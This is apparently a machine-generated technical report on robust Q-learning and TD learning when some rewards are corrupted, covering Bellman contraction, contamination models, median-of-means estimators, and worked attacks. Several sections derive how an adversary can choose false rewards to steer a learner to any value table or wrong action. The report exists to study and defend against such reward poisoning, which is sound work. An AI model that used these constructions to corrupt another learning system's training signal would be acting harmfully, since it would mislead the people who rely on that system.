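# Robust Bellman updates from past rewards: Q-learning and value estimation when some rewards are corrupted

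## Background: how rewards enter a Bellman update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner chooses actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and uses these rewards to make better choices. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action, which estimates how much reward the action will bring in the long run. The algorithm uses new data to correct these estimates, and each correction is called a Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

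An ordinary Bellman update treats the observed reward as correct, which is risky when some rewards are false. False rewards can come from malicious human raters, fake users of a recommendation system, or bad sensor readings in a self-driving car (Maity and Mitra, 2025, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*). A robust update replaces the latest reward with an estimate made from many past rewards, computed so that a few false ones cannot change it much. This section explains the ordinary update first, to show why that replacement is allowed and how a false reward affects the result.

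### States, actions and a worked example

The usual model is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state s and action a, it specifies a probability distribution over next states and a distribution of rewards with mean R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

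A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Q*(s, a), the optimal action value, is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Once the learner has Q*, it can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q*(s, a) in the current state s.

Suppose a forager moves between a poor site and a rich one, with γ = 0.8. Staying at the poor site gives a reward of 1 on average, and staying at the rich site gives 2. Moving gives no reward. A move from poor to rich succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves the forager where it was, while a move from rich to poor always succeeds.

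The Bellman optimality operator, written T, takes any table Q and returns a new one:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of the largest entry Q(s′, a′)

T replaces each entry of Q with the mean reward now plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged, so finding Q* means solving Q = TQ. If the forager always stays at the rich site, the value is v = 2 + 0.8v, so v = 10. Trying to move from the poor site until it works, then staying at the rich site, is worth m = 0.8 × (¾ × 10 + ¼ × m), so m = 7.5. Staying at the poor site once and moving afterwards is worth 1 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7, and leaving the rich site is worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. Applying T to these four values returns the same values, so they are Q*. The forager should therefore move when at the poor site and stay when at the rich site.

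There is also a way to get there without any algebra: start from a table of zeros and apply T again and again.

| State and action | Mean reward | After 1 application | After 2 | After 3 | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, stay | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 7 |
| Poor, move | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.52 | 7.5 |
| Rich, stay | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.88 | 10 |
| Rich, move | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 6 |

At first, staying at the poor site has a higher value in the table than moving, because the entries reflect only immediate rewards. By the third application of the update, the value of the rich site has propagated back and moving has the higher value, although every entry is still far too low.

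### Contraction, and the price of a wrong reward

Repeated application works because T is a contraction. Write ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for the largest gap between two tables at any single entry. Then ‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. The mean rewards are the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is a difference between two averages of maxima, which cannot exceed the largest gap between the tables, and the discount then shrinks it by γ. Convergence takes two lines:

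‖Qₖ − Q*‖ = ‖TQₖ₋₁ − TQ*‖ ≤ γ‖Qₖ₋₁ − Q*‖,

and therefore ‖Qₖ − Q*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖Q₀ − Q*‖.

For the forager, the largest error starts at 10 and falls to 8, 6.4 and then 5.12, the slowest rate the bound allows. It drops below 0.1 after 21 updates. The general formula in Chen and colleagues for the number of updates needed, (1/(1−γ)) × log(starting error / target error), gives about 23.

The same property prices a mistake in the rewards. Suppose someone replaces the true means R by wrong ones, each off by at most b. Call the resulting operator T′ and its fixed point Q′. Then

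‖Q′ − Q*‖ = ‖T′Q′ − TQ*‖ ≤ ‖T′Q′ − TQ′‖ + ‖TQ′ − TQ*‖ ≤ b + γ‖Q′ − Q*‖,

because T′ and T differ only in their reward term. Collecting the gap on the left gives

‖Q′ − Q*‖ ≤ b/(1−γ).

If each mean reward is estimated to within b, then Q* can be estimated to within b/(1−γ), ignoring other sources of error. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because raising every mean reward by exactly b raises every entry of Q* by exactly b/(1−γ), as the learner collects the extra b at every step forever. The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is 5 when γ = 0.8 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Much of the theory of robust Q-learning consists of making b small and then applying this multiplier.

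An error smaller than the bound can still change behaviour. If corruption raises the mean reward for staying at the poor site from 1 to 1.6 and leaves the other rewards unchanged, the bound allows an error of 3 in the table. The actual error is only 1, as the entry for staying rises from 7 to 8. But the entry for moving is now 7.6, so a forager who trusts the table stays. Under the true rewards, it collects 5 in the long run instead of the 7.5 it could have had.

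False rewards cause this kind of shift in ordinary Q-learning. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) considers an adversary who replaces rewards at random moments with draws from a fixed false distribution. Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, which has the same states and transitions but different mean rewards. The bound b/(1−γ) still applies, but it guarantees little if the adversary can make b arbitrarily large.

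### Q-learning and its step size

Applying T requires the mean rewards and the transition probabilities. A learner usually has neither. It has samples: it was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in state s′. Q-learning uses the sample in place of the averages:

Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1−α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Qₜ(s′, a′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the empirical Bellman operator, which replaces the true averages in T with one sampled reward and one sampled next state. Jiao and Li (2026) state in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that, with uncorrupted data, this operator gives an unbiased estimate of (TQₜ)(s, a), conditional on everything that has happened up to the current state and action.

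The number α, between 0 and 1, is the step size or learning rate. At α = 0.1 the newest bracket makes up a tenth of the entry, the one before it nine hundredths, and so on backwards. A large step learns fast and passes on most of the noise in each sample, while a small one averages over many samples and forgets its starting values slowly. The classical recipe lets the steps shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Under it the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Analyses with a fixed budget of T rounds often use one constant step instead; Maity and Mitra take log T/((1−γ)T) in their 2024 paper. (T here counts rounds and has nothing to do with the operator.)

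Chen and colleagues prove that when every entry gets a fresh sample in every round, Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴d²) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring all entries within a distance d of Q*. The error therefore falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The fourth power is inherent to Q-learning, while methods that first estimate the whole transition model need only the third.

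### Every pair at once, or one at a time

That result assumes synchronous sampling. In each round, a simulator supplies an independent reward and next state for every state-action pair, and the learner updates the whole table. This assumption is convenient for proofs and sometimes realistic, for instance when the simulator is software that can start from any state.

In asynchronous sampling, a learner follows a single stream of experience and updates only the entry for the state-action pair it visits. A fixed behaviour policy usually generates the stream, and it need not be a good policy as long as it tries every action in every state. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) identifies two quantities that distinguish this case. One is the minimum visitation probability λ_min, the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited pair, which *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*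 (2021) describes as the information bottleneck. The other is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the probability of visiting each pair barely depends on where the stream started.

The forager's behaviour policy strongly affects how often it tries each action at each site. If it tosses a fair coin between staying and moving, it spends 4/7 of its time at the poor site, and each of the two rich-site pairs makes up 3/14 of all steps. If it instead stays nine times in ten, the shares of the two sites do not change, but "rich, move" makes up only 3/70 of all steps, or about one in 23. Successive observations also resemble each other more. With each step, the influence of the starting site falls to an eighth of its previous value under the fair coin, but only to 0.825 of it when the forager stays nine times in ten.

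### Two places where data enter

The bracket in the Q-learning update contains two sampled quantities, the reward r and the next-state value, max over a′ of Qₜ(s′, a′). Chen and colleagues assume that rewards are deterministic and that the learner knows them in advance, so only the next state has to be sampled, though they add that this assumption can often be relaxed. Jiao and Li make the same assumption. It is harmless when rewards are uncorrupted and easy to learn, but it excludes the corrupted rewards that this report is about.

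A false reward enters the table through the reward term of an update and spreads through the estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the forager's table already equals Q*, with α = 0.1, and a single reward for staying at the poor site is recorded as 1,000 when it should be about 1. The entry for "poor, stay" jumps from 7 to 106.9. The next time the forager leaves the rich site, the update uses this inflated entry as the value of the poor site and raises "rich, move" from 6 to about 14. Staying at the rich site is worth 10, so leaving now has the higher entry, even though no reward at the rich site was corrupted. Using current estimates to build new ones is called bootstrapping. It also makes the error slow to fade, because each update to "poor, stay" uses the inflated entry to estimate future value. Each further visit with a correct reward therefore removes only about 2 percent of the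 error.

In their 2024 analysis Maity and Mitra separate the two doors by rewriting the update as

Qₜ₊₁ = (1−α) Qₜ + α ( TQₜ + reward error + next-state error ).

If next states are uncorrupted, the next-state error averages to zero given the past, and a small step size smooths it out. The reward error also averages to zero if the rewards are uncorrupted and the update uses newly observed ones. Corrupted rewards give the reward error a persistent bias that no step size can remove. If this bias is at most b, the largest error in the table settles at no more than b/(1−γ), apart from the noise, which is the same bound as before.

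The reward term is the part of the update that needs repair, and the learner can repair it with past data. Each visit to a state-action pair draws its uncorrupted reward from the same distribution, with mean R(s, a). The first and hundredth uncorrupted rewards for "poor, stay" are therefore measurements of the same number, whatever values the table held at the time, so the learner can pool them. The average of N uncorrupted rewards, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/N. Pooling also gives the learner more samples against which a corrupted reward may stand out, which helps robust estimators such as the trimmed mean. Pooling relies on the reward distribution staying fixed, because if it drifts, even uncorrupted old rewards can bias the estimate.

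A learner cannot pool next-state values in this way, because they depend on the table. Starting from the zero table, the average next-state value for the pair "poor, move" is 1.75 after one application of T, 3.15 after two, and 9.375 at Q*. A learner that averaged the values recorded along the way would be averaging different quantities, nearly all of them too low.

Only the stored next-state values go out of date as the Q-table changes. The transition probabilities are as fixed as the rewards, so a learner could store the next states and look up their values again in the current table. This requires keeping a model of the transitions, which takes memory of order S²A for S states and A actions, while the Q-table needs only SA. Alternatively, the learner can freeze the table during each batch of steps, as Maity and Mitra (2026) do in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption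 via Batching*, so that all next-state values collected for a state-action pair within the batch have the same mean. The simplest approach, used in their 2024 algorithm, combines an estimate from all past rewards with the value of a single fresh next state.

### Another meaning of "robust Bellman operator"

A search for "robust Bellman update" will mostly find work on a different problem, distributionally robust reinforcement learning. Mandal, Srikant and Murthy (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Distributionally Robust TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a setting where the data come from a nominal model but the policy may later have to work in a different environment. The "robust Bellman operator" of that literature replaces the average over next states with the worst average that any transition distribution in a prescribed uncertainty set can produce. Applied to the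 forager, it might value a move to the rich site as though it succeeded only half the time. The learner therefore uses accurate data to estimate a more cautious table than Q*, whereas a learner with corrupted rewards still tries to estimate Q* itself. The two literatures use similar names. Chen and colleagues define an "empirical robust Bellman operator" that plans for the worst case over estimated transitions, but the robust empirical Bellman operator of Maity and Mitra contains a robust estimate of the mean reward. Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, call their worst-case method "robust Q-learning" and build its uncertainty set from a contamination model, a mixture of the nominal transition distribution with an arbitrary one. The formula looks like the standard description of data in which a small fraction is false, but it describes the transitions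 that a policy might face, and the learner's samples are clean.

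## State what the adversary can do and measure the damage

An adversary who can replace every reward can make the learner learn any values. Analyses of corrupted rewards therefore cap the share of rewards that the adversary can replace, written ε, but don't limit the size of the false values. The two usual caps come from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly false data, and differ in whether chance or the adversary picks which rewards become false. Either is often workable for estimating a single mean, but a Q-learner has to estimate a separate mean for every state-action pair, and the choice of cap can then determine whether learning is possible.

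### Huber contamination: chance picks the moment

In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each sample follows the true distribution with probability 1−ε and a distribution of the adversary's choosing with probability ε. Maity and Mitra carry this over to a stream of rewards in their paper on asynchronous Q-learning. At step t the learner observes

yₜ = (1 − Yₜ) rₜ + Yₜ zₜ

where rₜ is the genuine reward, zₜ is the false one, and Yₜ is a coin toss that equals 1 with probability ε, which must be below 1/2. The toss is independent of the past and of everything else in the problem. The adversary can set zₜ to any number and can base it on the history, the time and the current state-action pair. Huber's original adversary had less freedom and settled on one false distribution in advance. What neither adversary can do is choose when the coin comes up 1. (In their 2026 paper on batching,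 Maity and Mitra toss a second coin for the observed next state.)

The number of false rewards is then random. With ε = 0.01, a history of 1,000 rewards contains 10 false ones on average, give or take about 3, and as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, nothing bounds the number strictly. For M rewards and a small δ, Maity and Mitra prove that with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the number stays below

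(3/2) ε′M, where ε′ = ε + (32/(3M)) log(4/δ).

At δ = 0.01, this bound allows 246 false rewards in 10,000, where the average is 100. For a history of only 100 rewards it allows 97, which is almost no limit, even though the actual probability of more than five is below one in a thousand. This looseness helps explain why proofs in this area require a wait before the learner uses its estimates.

### Strong contamination: the adversary picks

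Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define strong contamination for a fixed data set. The adversary inspects n genuine samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values.

This adversary can erase real rewards as well as insert false ones. Suppose an action gives a reward of 200 with probability 1/200 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 1. About 50 of 10,000 rewards will be 200s. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can replace all of them with zeros, so the learner observes only zeros. Under Huber contamination, rewards are selected for corruption at random, so only about one in a hundred of the 200s would be affected. The Huber adversary can still insert false 200s, which are indistinguishable from real ones.

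If the learner updates as it goes, we also need to limit when the adversary can corrupt rewards. Maity and Mitra (2024) give such a limit for synchronous sampling. The adversary can change the rewards of all state-action pairs in a round, but for every t, it can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds.

Requiring the cap to hold "for every t" prevents the adversary from corrupting most of the early history. With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, a cap on only the whole run would let the adversary corrupt all of the first 100 rounds, and more than half of the learner's history would be false until round 200. Under the actual rule, no round before round 100 can be corrupted, and every pair's history is always at least 99 percent genuine. A robust estimate from that history can therefore have a guarantee at each update, once it has enough samples.

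The rule allows the adversary to leave 9,900 rounds untouched and then falsify the last 100 in a row. After those 100 updates, an ordinary Q-learner with a constant step size of 0.1 gives the old entry a weight of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, so its table depends almost entirely on false rewards. Under Huber contamination, the chance that a given run of 100 rounds is all false is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The evidence is mixed on how much the strong adversary gains from seeing the data first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares an adversary who looks at the samples with an "oblivious" one, who must commit beforehand to which samples to corrupt and how, and finds sharp separations between them in mean testing. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for a given type of corruption, seeing the sample makes no essential difference if the learner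 can collect a larger one. This result also covers Huber's model. In reinforcement learning, choosing where the false rewards go seems to be the more dangerous power.

### Attacks on rarely visited pairs

Under synchronous sampling, every pair has the same number of rewards, so a cap on false rounds is also a cap on each pair's false rewards. With a single stream of experience this protection disappears. Suppose the adversary may falsify 1 percent of steps and can pick them freely. Over 10,000 steps it has 100 false rewards to place:

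| Pair's share of steps | Visits | Most false rewards if the adversary picks the steps | Average false rewards under Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 50 (1%) |
| 5% | 500 | 100 (20%) | 5 (1%) |
| 2% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 2 (1%) |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0.5 (1%) |

In general, the adversary can falsify up to a fraction min(1, ε/λ) of the rewards for a pair that accounts for a fraction λ of all steps. If a pair has 0.5 percent of the steps, the adversary can falsify all its rewards and still have half its budget left. The "for every t" rule hardly helps, because it protects only visits early in the run, before the budget has built up. Under Huber contamination, the same pair has about a 60 percent chance of having no false rewards among its 50.

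The forager from the previous section is exposed in this way when it stays put nine times in ten. The pair "rich, move" then makes up 3/70 of all steps. At ε = 0.01 a targeted attack can falsify 23 percent of that pair's rewards, and at ε = 0.03 it can falsify most of them (70 percent).

More data do not help, because the adversary's budget grows with the data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound on the loss of any algorithm that learns from a recorded data set in which the adversary may replace any fraction ε of the entries. With S states and A actions, some state-action pair makes up at most 1/(SA) of the data. By using its whole budget on that pair, the adversary can shift the pair's average reward by SAε, for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose this rarely visited pair appears better than another by half that amount.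 Either the data are genuine and it is better, or the adversary has inflated its rewards and it is worse. The learner cannot distinguish these cases, so whichever pair it chooses, it loses at least SAHε/2 in one of them, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

With 10 pairs and ε = 0.01, that is 0.05 per step. With 100 pairs the problem is hopeless, even if the learner visits all of them equally often, since the adversary can then corrupt every reward for one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task effect, because the learner has to estimate SA separate means while the adversary can concentrate on one. Their construction also works for an adversary who changes only rewards and knows how often each pair occurs but never sees the data, so the harm comes from choosing which pair to corrupt and hardly at all from seeing the data.

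This explains why Maity and Mitra assume Huber contamination when they move to a single stream. After t steps, a pair has about λt rewards, of which about ελt are false, so genuine rewards stay in the majority for every pair, however rarely it is visited. The assumption is natural for a sensor that glitches at random, but much less so for some of the malicious cases that motivate the subject. Fake users of a recommendation system would presumably all review the same product, and a proof that relies on rewards being corrupted at random does not cover them.

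### What ordinary Q-learning converges to

Ordinary Q-learning fails even against the Huber adversary, and the adversary doesn't need to be clever. Suppose that whenever the coin allows it, the adversary draws the false reward for (s, a) from a fixed distribution with mean C(s, a) and finite variance. The observed rewards then have mean

R̃(s, a) = (1−ε) R(s, a) + ε C(s, a).

Let T̃ be the Bellman optimality operator with R̃ in place of R. With the classical shrinking step sizes, the table converges with probability 1 to Q̃, the unique fixed point of T̃, as Maity and Mitra (2024) prove.

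The proof is short. T̃ is a contraction for the same reason as T, so it has exactly one fixed point. Given the past, the bracket in the Q-learning update has mean (T̃Qₜ)(s, a), because the observed reward has mean R̃(s, a) and the next state is uncorrupted. The learner is therefore running standard Q-learning on a decision process that differs from the true one only in its mean rewards, R̃, so by the classical convergence theorem its estimates converge to Q̃. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) proves the classical theorem using only one outside result from stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy iterative updates.

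How far is Q̃ from Q*? Let g be the largest gap |C(s, a) − R(s, a)| over all pairs. The largest error in the mean rewards is εg, so the bound from the previous section gives ‖Q̃ − Q*‖ ≤ εg/(1−γ). There is also a bound in the other direction. Since T̃Q̃ = Q̃ and TQ* = Q*,

εg = ‖T̃Q̃ − TQ̃‖ ≤ ‖Q̃ − Q*‖ + ‖TQ* − TQ̃‖ ≤ (1+γ) ‖Q̃ − Q*‖,

and therefore ‖Q̃ − Q*‖ ≥ εg/(1+γ). The damage grows in proportion to g, and the adversary can make g as large as it likes. A smaller ε only means that it has to write larger numbers.

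In fact the adversary can choose the final table outright. For any target table W, it works out the mean rewards that would make W a fixed point,

R̃(s, a) = W(s, a) − γ × the average, over next states s′, of the largest entry W(s′, a′),

and sets C = (R̃ − (1−ε)R)/ε. And if it doesn't care where the table ends up, it can stop it from settling at all. With a step size of 1/t, a false reward of size t moves the entry by about 1, no matter how late it comes.

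*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) gives a related result for an adversary that falsifies costs instead of rewards. Q-learning again converges to the unique fixed point of a perturbed map if the false costs are bounded and stay the same for each state-action pair. This adversary can falsify every observation, so it doesn't need large errors. An adversary that can corrupt only a fraction ε = 0.01 of observations must make each error roughly a hundred times as large to get the same effect.

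### A worked attack with five states

Maity and Mitra use a small decision process to show the effect on behaviour. In state 1 the learner chooses between left, which gives a reward of d, and right, which gives −d. Left leads to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 5, and right has symmetric outcomes. States 2 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step whatever the learner does. At each step in these states, the process stays where it is with probability p and otherwise moves to state 4 or 5, where it remains permanently and receives no reward.

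States 2 and 3 are worth 1/(1−γp) each. Both actions in state 1 thus have the same expected future, worth β = γp/(1−γp), and only the immediate reward separates them. All genuine rewards are deterministic. The adversary leaves states 2 to 5 alone. In state 1, with probability ε, it reports −C for left and C for right, where

C = ((2−ε)d + κ)/ε

and κ is any positive number. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1, this gives C = (1.99 + 1)/0.01 = 299. The observed mean for left becomes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2, and for right it becomes +2. Taking γ = 0.8 and p = 0.5 as an example, β is 0.67 and the table looks like this:

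| Action in state 1 | True mean reward | Observed mean reward | Q* | Limit of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 | 1.67 | −1.33 |
| Right | −1 | 2 | −0.33 | 2.67 |

Both entries are off by 3, which is 2d + κ, and the learner now prefers the wrong action even though 99 percent of its rewards were correct. A smaller attack would also flip the action, since any C above 99 is enough. Increasing C further increases the value error without limit. At κ = 1,000, the attack has size 100,199 and the entries are off by 1,002.

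The loss in actual reward, however, is bounded. The learner loses 2d = 2 in state 1 by going right instead of left, whether its table is off by 3 or by 1,002. Bounds on the value error can therefore make an attack look worse than its effect on behaviour. The value error is still a problem if someone uses the values themselves, for instance as profit forecasts.

A reading of −299 among hundreds of 1s is easy to spot. The learner could ignore anything outside the range from −1 to 1, because rewards in this example are bounded and the learner knows the bound. With heavy-tailed rewards, where the theory assumes only a finite variance, a very large reward may well be genuine.

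### Temporal difference learning can end up anywhere

The same weakness affects temporal difference learning, or TD learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of looking for the best one. With many states, it usually describes each state s by a vector of K features φ(s) and estimates the state's value as φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a vector of K weights. The simplest version, TD(0), updates the weights after each step:

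θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ( rₜ + γ φ(sₜ₊₁)ᵀθₜ − φ(sₜ)ᵀθₜ ) φ(sₜ)

Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, P for the transition matrix under the policy, D for the diagonal matrix of long-run shares of time in each state, and R for the vector of mean rewards. With genuine rewards TD(0) converges to θ* = −A⁻¹ΦᵀDR, where A = ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, let the adversary report a fixed false reward C(s) with probability ε at each visit to s. The observed mean is again a mixture, and since rewards enter the limit only through R, the new limit is

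θ̃ = (1−ε) θ* + ε (−A⁻¹ΦᵀDC).

To move the limit to any chosen point w, the adversary reports

C = (1/ε) D⁻¹ Φ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ A ((1−ε)θ* − w).

Substituting this into the formula for θ̃ cancels D with D⁻¹, ΦᵀΦ with its inverse, and A⁻¹ with A. The second term becomes w − (1−ε)θ*, so θ̃ = w. The inverses exist if the policy keeps returning to every state and no feature is a linear combination of the others.

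We return to the forager, with γ = 0.8, one feature per site and a policy that chooses to stay or move with equal probability. The mean reward per step is 0.5 at the poor site and 1 at the rich site, and the true values of the two sites are 3.33 and 3.89. To make the learner value the poor site at 10 and the rich site at 0, the adversary must shift the observed mean rewards to 5 and −4. At ε = 0.01, it can do this with false rewards of 450.5 at the poor site and −499 at the rich site.

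### What a small corrupted fraction leaves out

Both models assume that most rewards for the state-action pair being estimated are genuine. Estimation breaks down at ε = 1/2 because the data look the same whether the true reward is 1 and the adversary reports 3 half the time, or the true reward is 3 and the adversary reports 1 half the time. A sensor that is biased in most of its readings violates the assumption, as does an incorrectly written reward function that returns the wrong number on every sample.

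*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies failures of this kind. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading. False rewards may be a tiny fraction of all the rewards the robot has recorded, but every reward it records in the shower is false, so a trimmed mean or median of those readings is as wrong as any single reading. A robot that acts on its estimates will also go back to the shower, so the overall share of false rewards grows as it learns, whereas ε is fixed in the Huber model. The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem for such problems. It also shows that Bayesian agents that account for the corruption can still do nearly as badly as possible compared with the best policy, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

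Faults that come in bursts are an intermediate case. If a sensor fails for an hour, the corruptions are not independent. A learner that spends that hour in a small part of the state space may collect mostly false rewards for the state-action pairs there, even though only a tiny share of the rewards over a whole year are false.

Only the mean reward matters to ordinary Q-learning, so a rare, large error can have the same effect as a constant, small one. In the previous section, the forager stayed at the poor site once its mean reward there appeared to be 1.6 instead of 1. If the true reward is always 1, an adversary can produce that mean by reporting 61 on one percent of visits, and a sensor can produce it by reading 0.6 too high every time. A robust estimator can discount the 61s because the other 99 percent of readings are 1. The miscalibrated sensor returns 1.6 on every visit, so the forager's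 history contains no reading that would reveal the error.

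## Choose an estimator of the mean reward

For each state-action pair, the learner has M recorded rewards, roughly a fraction ε of them false, and must estimate the mean μ = R(s, a) of the genuine ones. If the estimate for every pair is within b of its μ, the lasting error in the table is at most b/(1−γ). This section compares five estimators by how small they make b, how much corruption they tolerate and what prior information they require.

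The running example is a reward that is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, its median is 0, and its variance is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, so σ = 3. Many learning problems have rewards like this, which are zero at most steps and occasionally positive. They are difficult for robust statistics because a rare genuine reward closely resembles an outlier.

### The plain mean and the median

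The plain mean needs no prior knowledge, but a single false reward can shift it by any amount, since a false reward of size z shifts it by about z/M and z has no limit. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) describes this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can push an estimator to infinity. For the mean of N genuine observations it is 1/(N+1), because adding one false observation is enough, and for the median it is 1/2.

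The plain mean also does badly on uncorrupted rewards if they are heavy-tailed. According to *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), if the learner can assume only a finite variance, the best error bound for the mean that holds with probability 1−δ is of order σ/√(δM). Better estimators achieve σ√(log(2/δ)/M). With M = 10,000 and δ equal to one in a million, the first expression is 10σ and the second is about 0.04σ. A learner that recomputes its estimates at thousands of steps needs failure probabilities that small, so a robust estimator can be useful even when no rewards are corrupted.

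The median is the middle value after sorting. Fewer than half the rewards, however extreme, cannot drag it outside the range of the genuine ones. The trouble is that it estimates the wrong quantity. Writing m₀ for the true median,

|μ − m₀| ≤ E|X − m₀| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ,

where the middle step holds because the median minimises the average absolute distance. So the median can never miss the mean by more than one standard deviation, but it can miss by a good part of one, and more data will not help. In the example it returns 0 instead of 1. A forager whose two sites both pay out one time in ten would estimate every reward as 0 and have no reason to prefer either site.

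For symmetric rewards the median and the mean coincide, and then the median is excellent. Take Gaussian rewards with ε = 0.01 and let a Huber adversary make every false reward enormous. The middle of the contaminated data sits at the 50.5th percentile of the genuine distribution, which is only 0.013σ above the mean. (If the genuine rewards for a pair do not vary at all, the median recovers them exactly, a case that a later section takes up.)

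### Median of means

Median of means is a compromise between the mean and the median. The learner splits the M rewards into buckets of m, averages each bucket, and takes the median of the averages. This gives the median of the rewards when m = 1 and their mean when m = M. Averaging moves the middle of the distribution towards μ, and taking the median limits the effect of a few corrupted buckets.

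The error can be derived in a few lines. There are M/m buckets, the adversary can change εM rewards, and each false reward spoils at most one bucket. The spoiled share of the buckets is therefore at most

εM ÷ (M/m) = εm.

If this share reaches 1/2 the adversary controls the median, so m has to stay below 1/(2ε). The average of a clean bucket has mean μ and variance σ²/m, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lies more than t away from μ with probability at most σ²/(mt²). The median is within t of μ as long as more than half the buckets are both clean and within t. With many buckets, that holds if

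εm + σ²/(mt²) < 1/2, or equivalently t > σ/√(m(1/2 − εm)).

The product m(1/2 − εm) is largest at m = 1/(4ε), where it equals 1/(16ε), so the error is at most about 4σ√ε. Bigger buckets would reduce the noise further, but most buckets contain a false reward once they hold more than about 1/ε rewards each. Even an average of 1/ε rewards has a standard deviation of σ√ε.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, turn this argument into a theorem for strong contamination. Their number of buckets is the larger of cεM and log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/c)², for some c above 2 and at most 2.5. With probability at least 1−δ the error is then at most a constant times

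σ ( √(log(2/δ)/M) + √ε ).

The first term is the statistical error and the second is the corruption bias. They are equal at M = log(2/δ)/ε, which is about 530 rewards when δ = ε = 0.01. More rewards than that reduce the total error only a little.

The theorem covers corruption up to ε = 0.4, but its guarantee is weak at that level. With c = 2.5, the rule then sets the number of buckets to M, so each bucket holds one reward and the estimator is the plain median. The median of the genuine rewards is always within σ of their mean, so guaranteeing an error of order σ√0.4 adds little. The same reservation applies to *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020), which proves that the estimator can handle up to 50 percent outliers, but with a worse constant.

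### How large should a bucket be?

The table below shows what goes wrong at either extreme for the example reward, whose true mean is 1. It assumes Huber contamination with ε = 0.01 and enough buckets to make sampling noise negligible.

| Rewards per bucket | Estimate without corruption | Buckets with a false reward | Estimate if false rewards are hugely negative | Estimate if false rewards are hugely positive |
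|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain median) | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 39% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | no limit | no limit |

A bucket of 3 contains only zeros with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, so the median of the bucket averages is 0, with or without an adversary. A bucket of 20 contains two 10s on average, and the median count is also two, so the estimate is 20/20 = 1. The chance that such a bucket contains at least one false reward is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. For buckets of 100 the chance is 63 percent, so most averages include a false reward and the adversary can set the estimate to anything.

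The estimate in the row for 20 is only barely 0.5. Hugely negative rewards put 18 percent of the buckets at the bottom of the order, so the overall median falls at the 38.9th percentile of the clean buckets, just within the 39.2 percent that contain at most one 10. The row for 10 is exactly right, but that is also a coincidence, because a bucket of 10 rewards with a single payoff averages exactly 1. With buckets of 8, the estimate would be 1.25.

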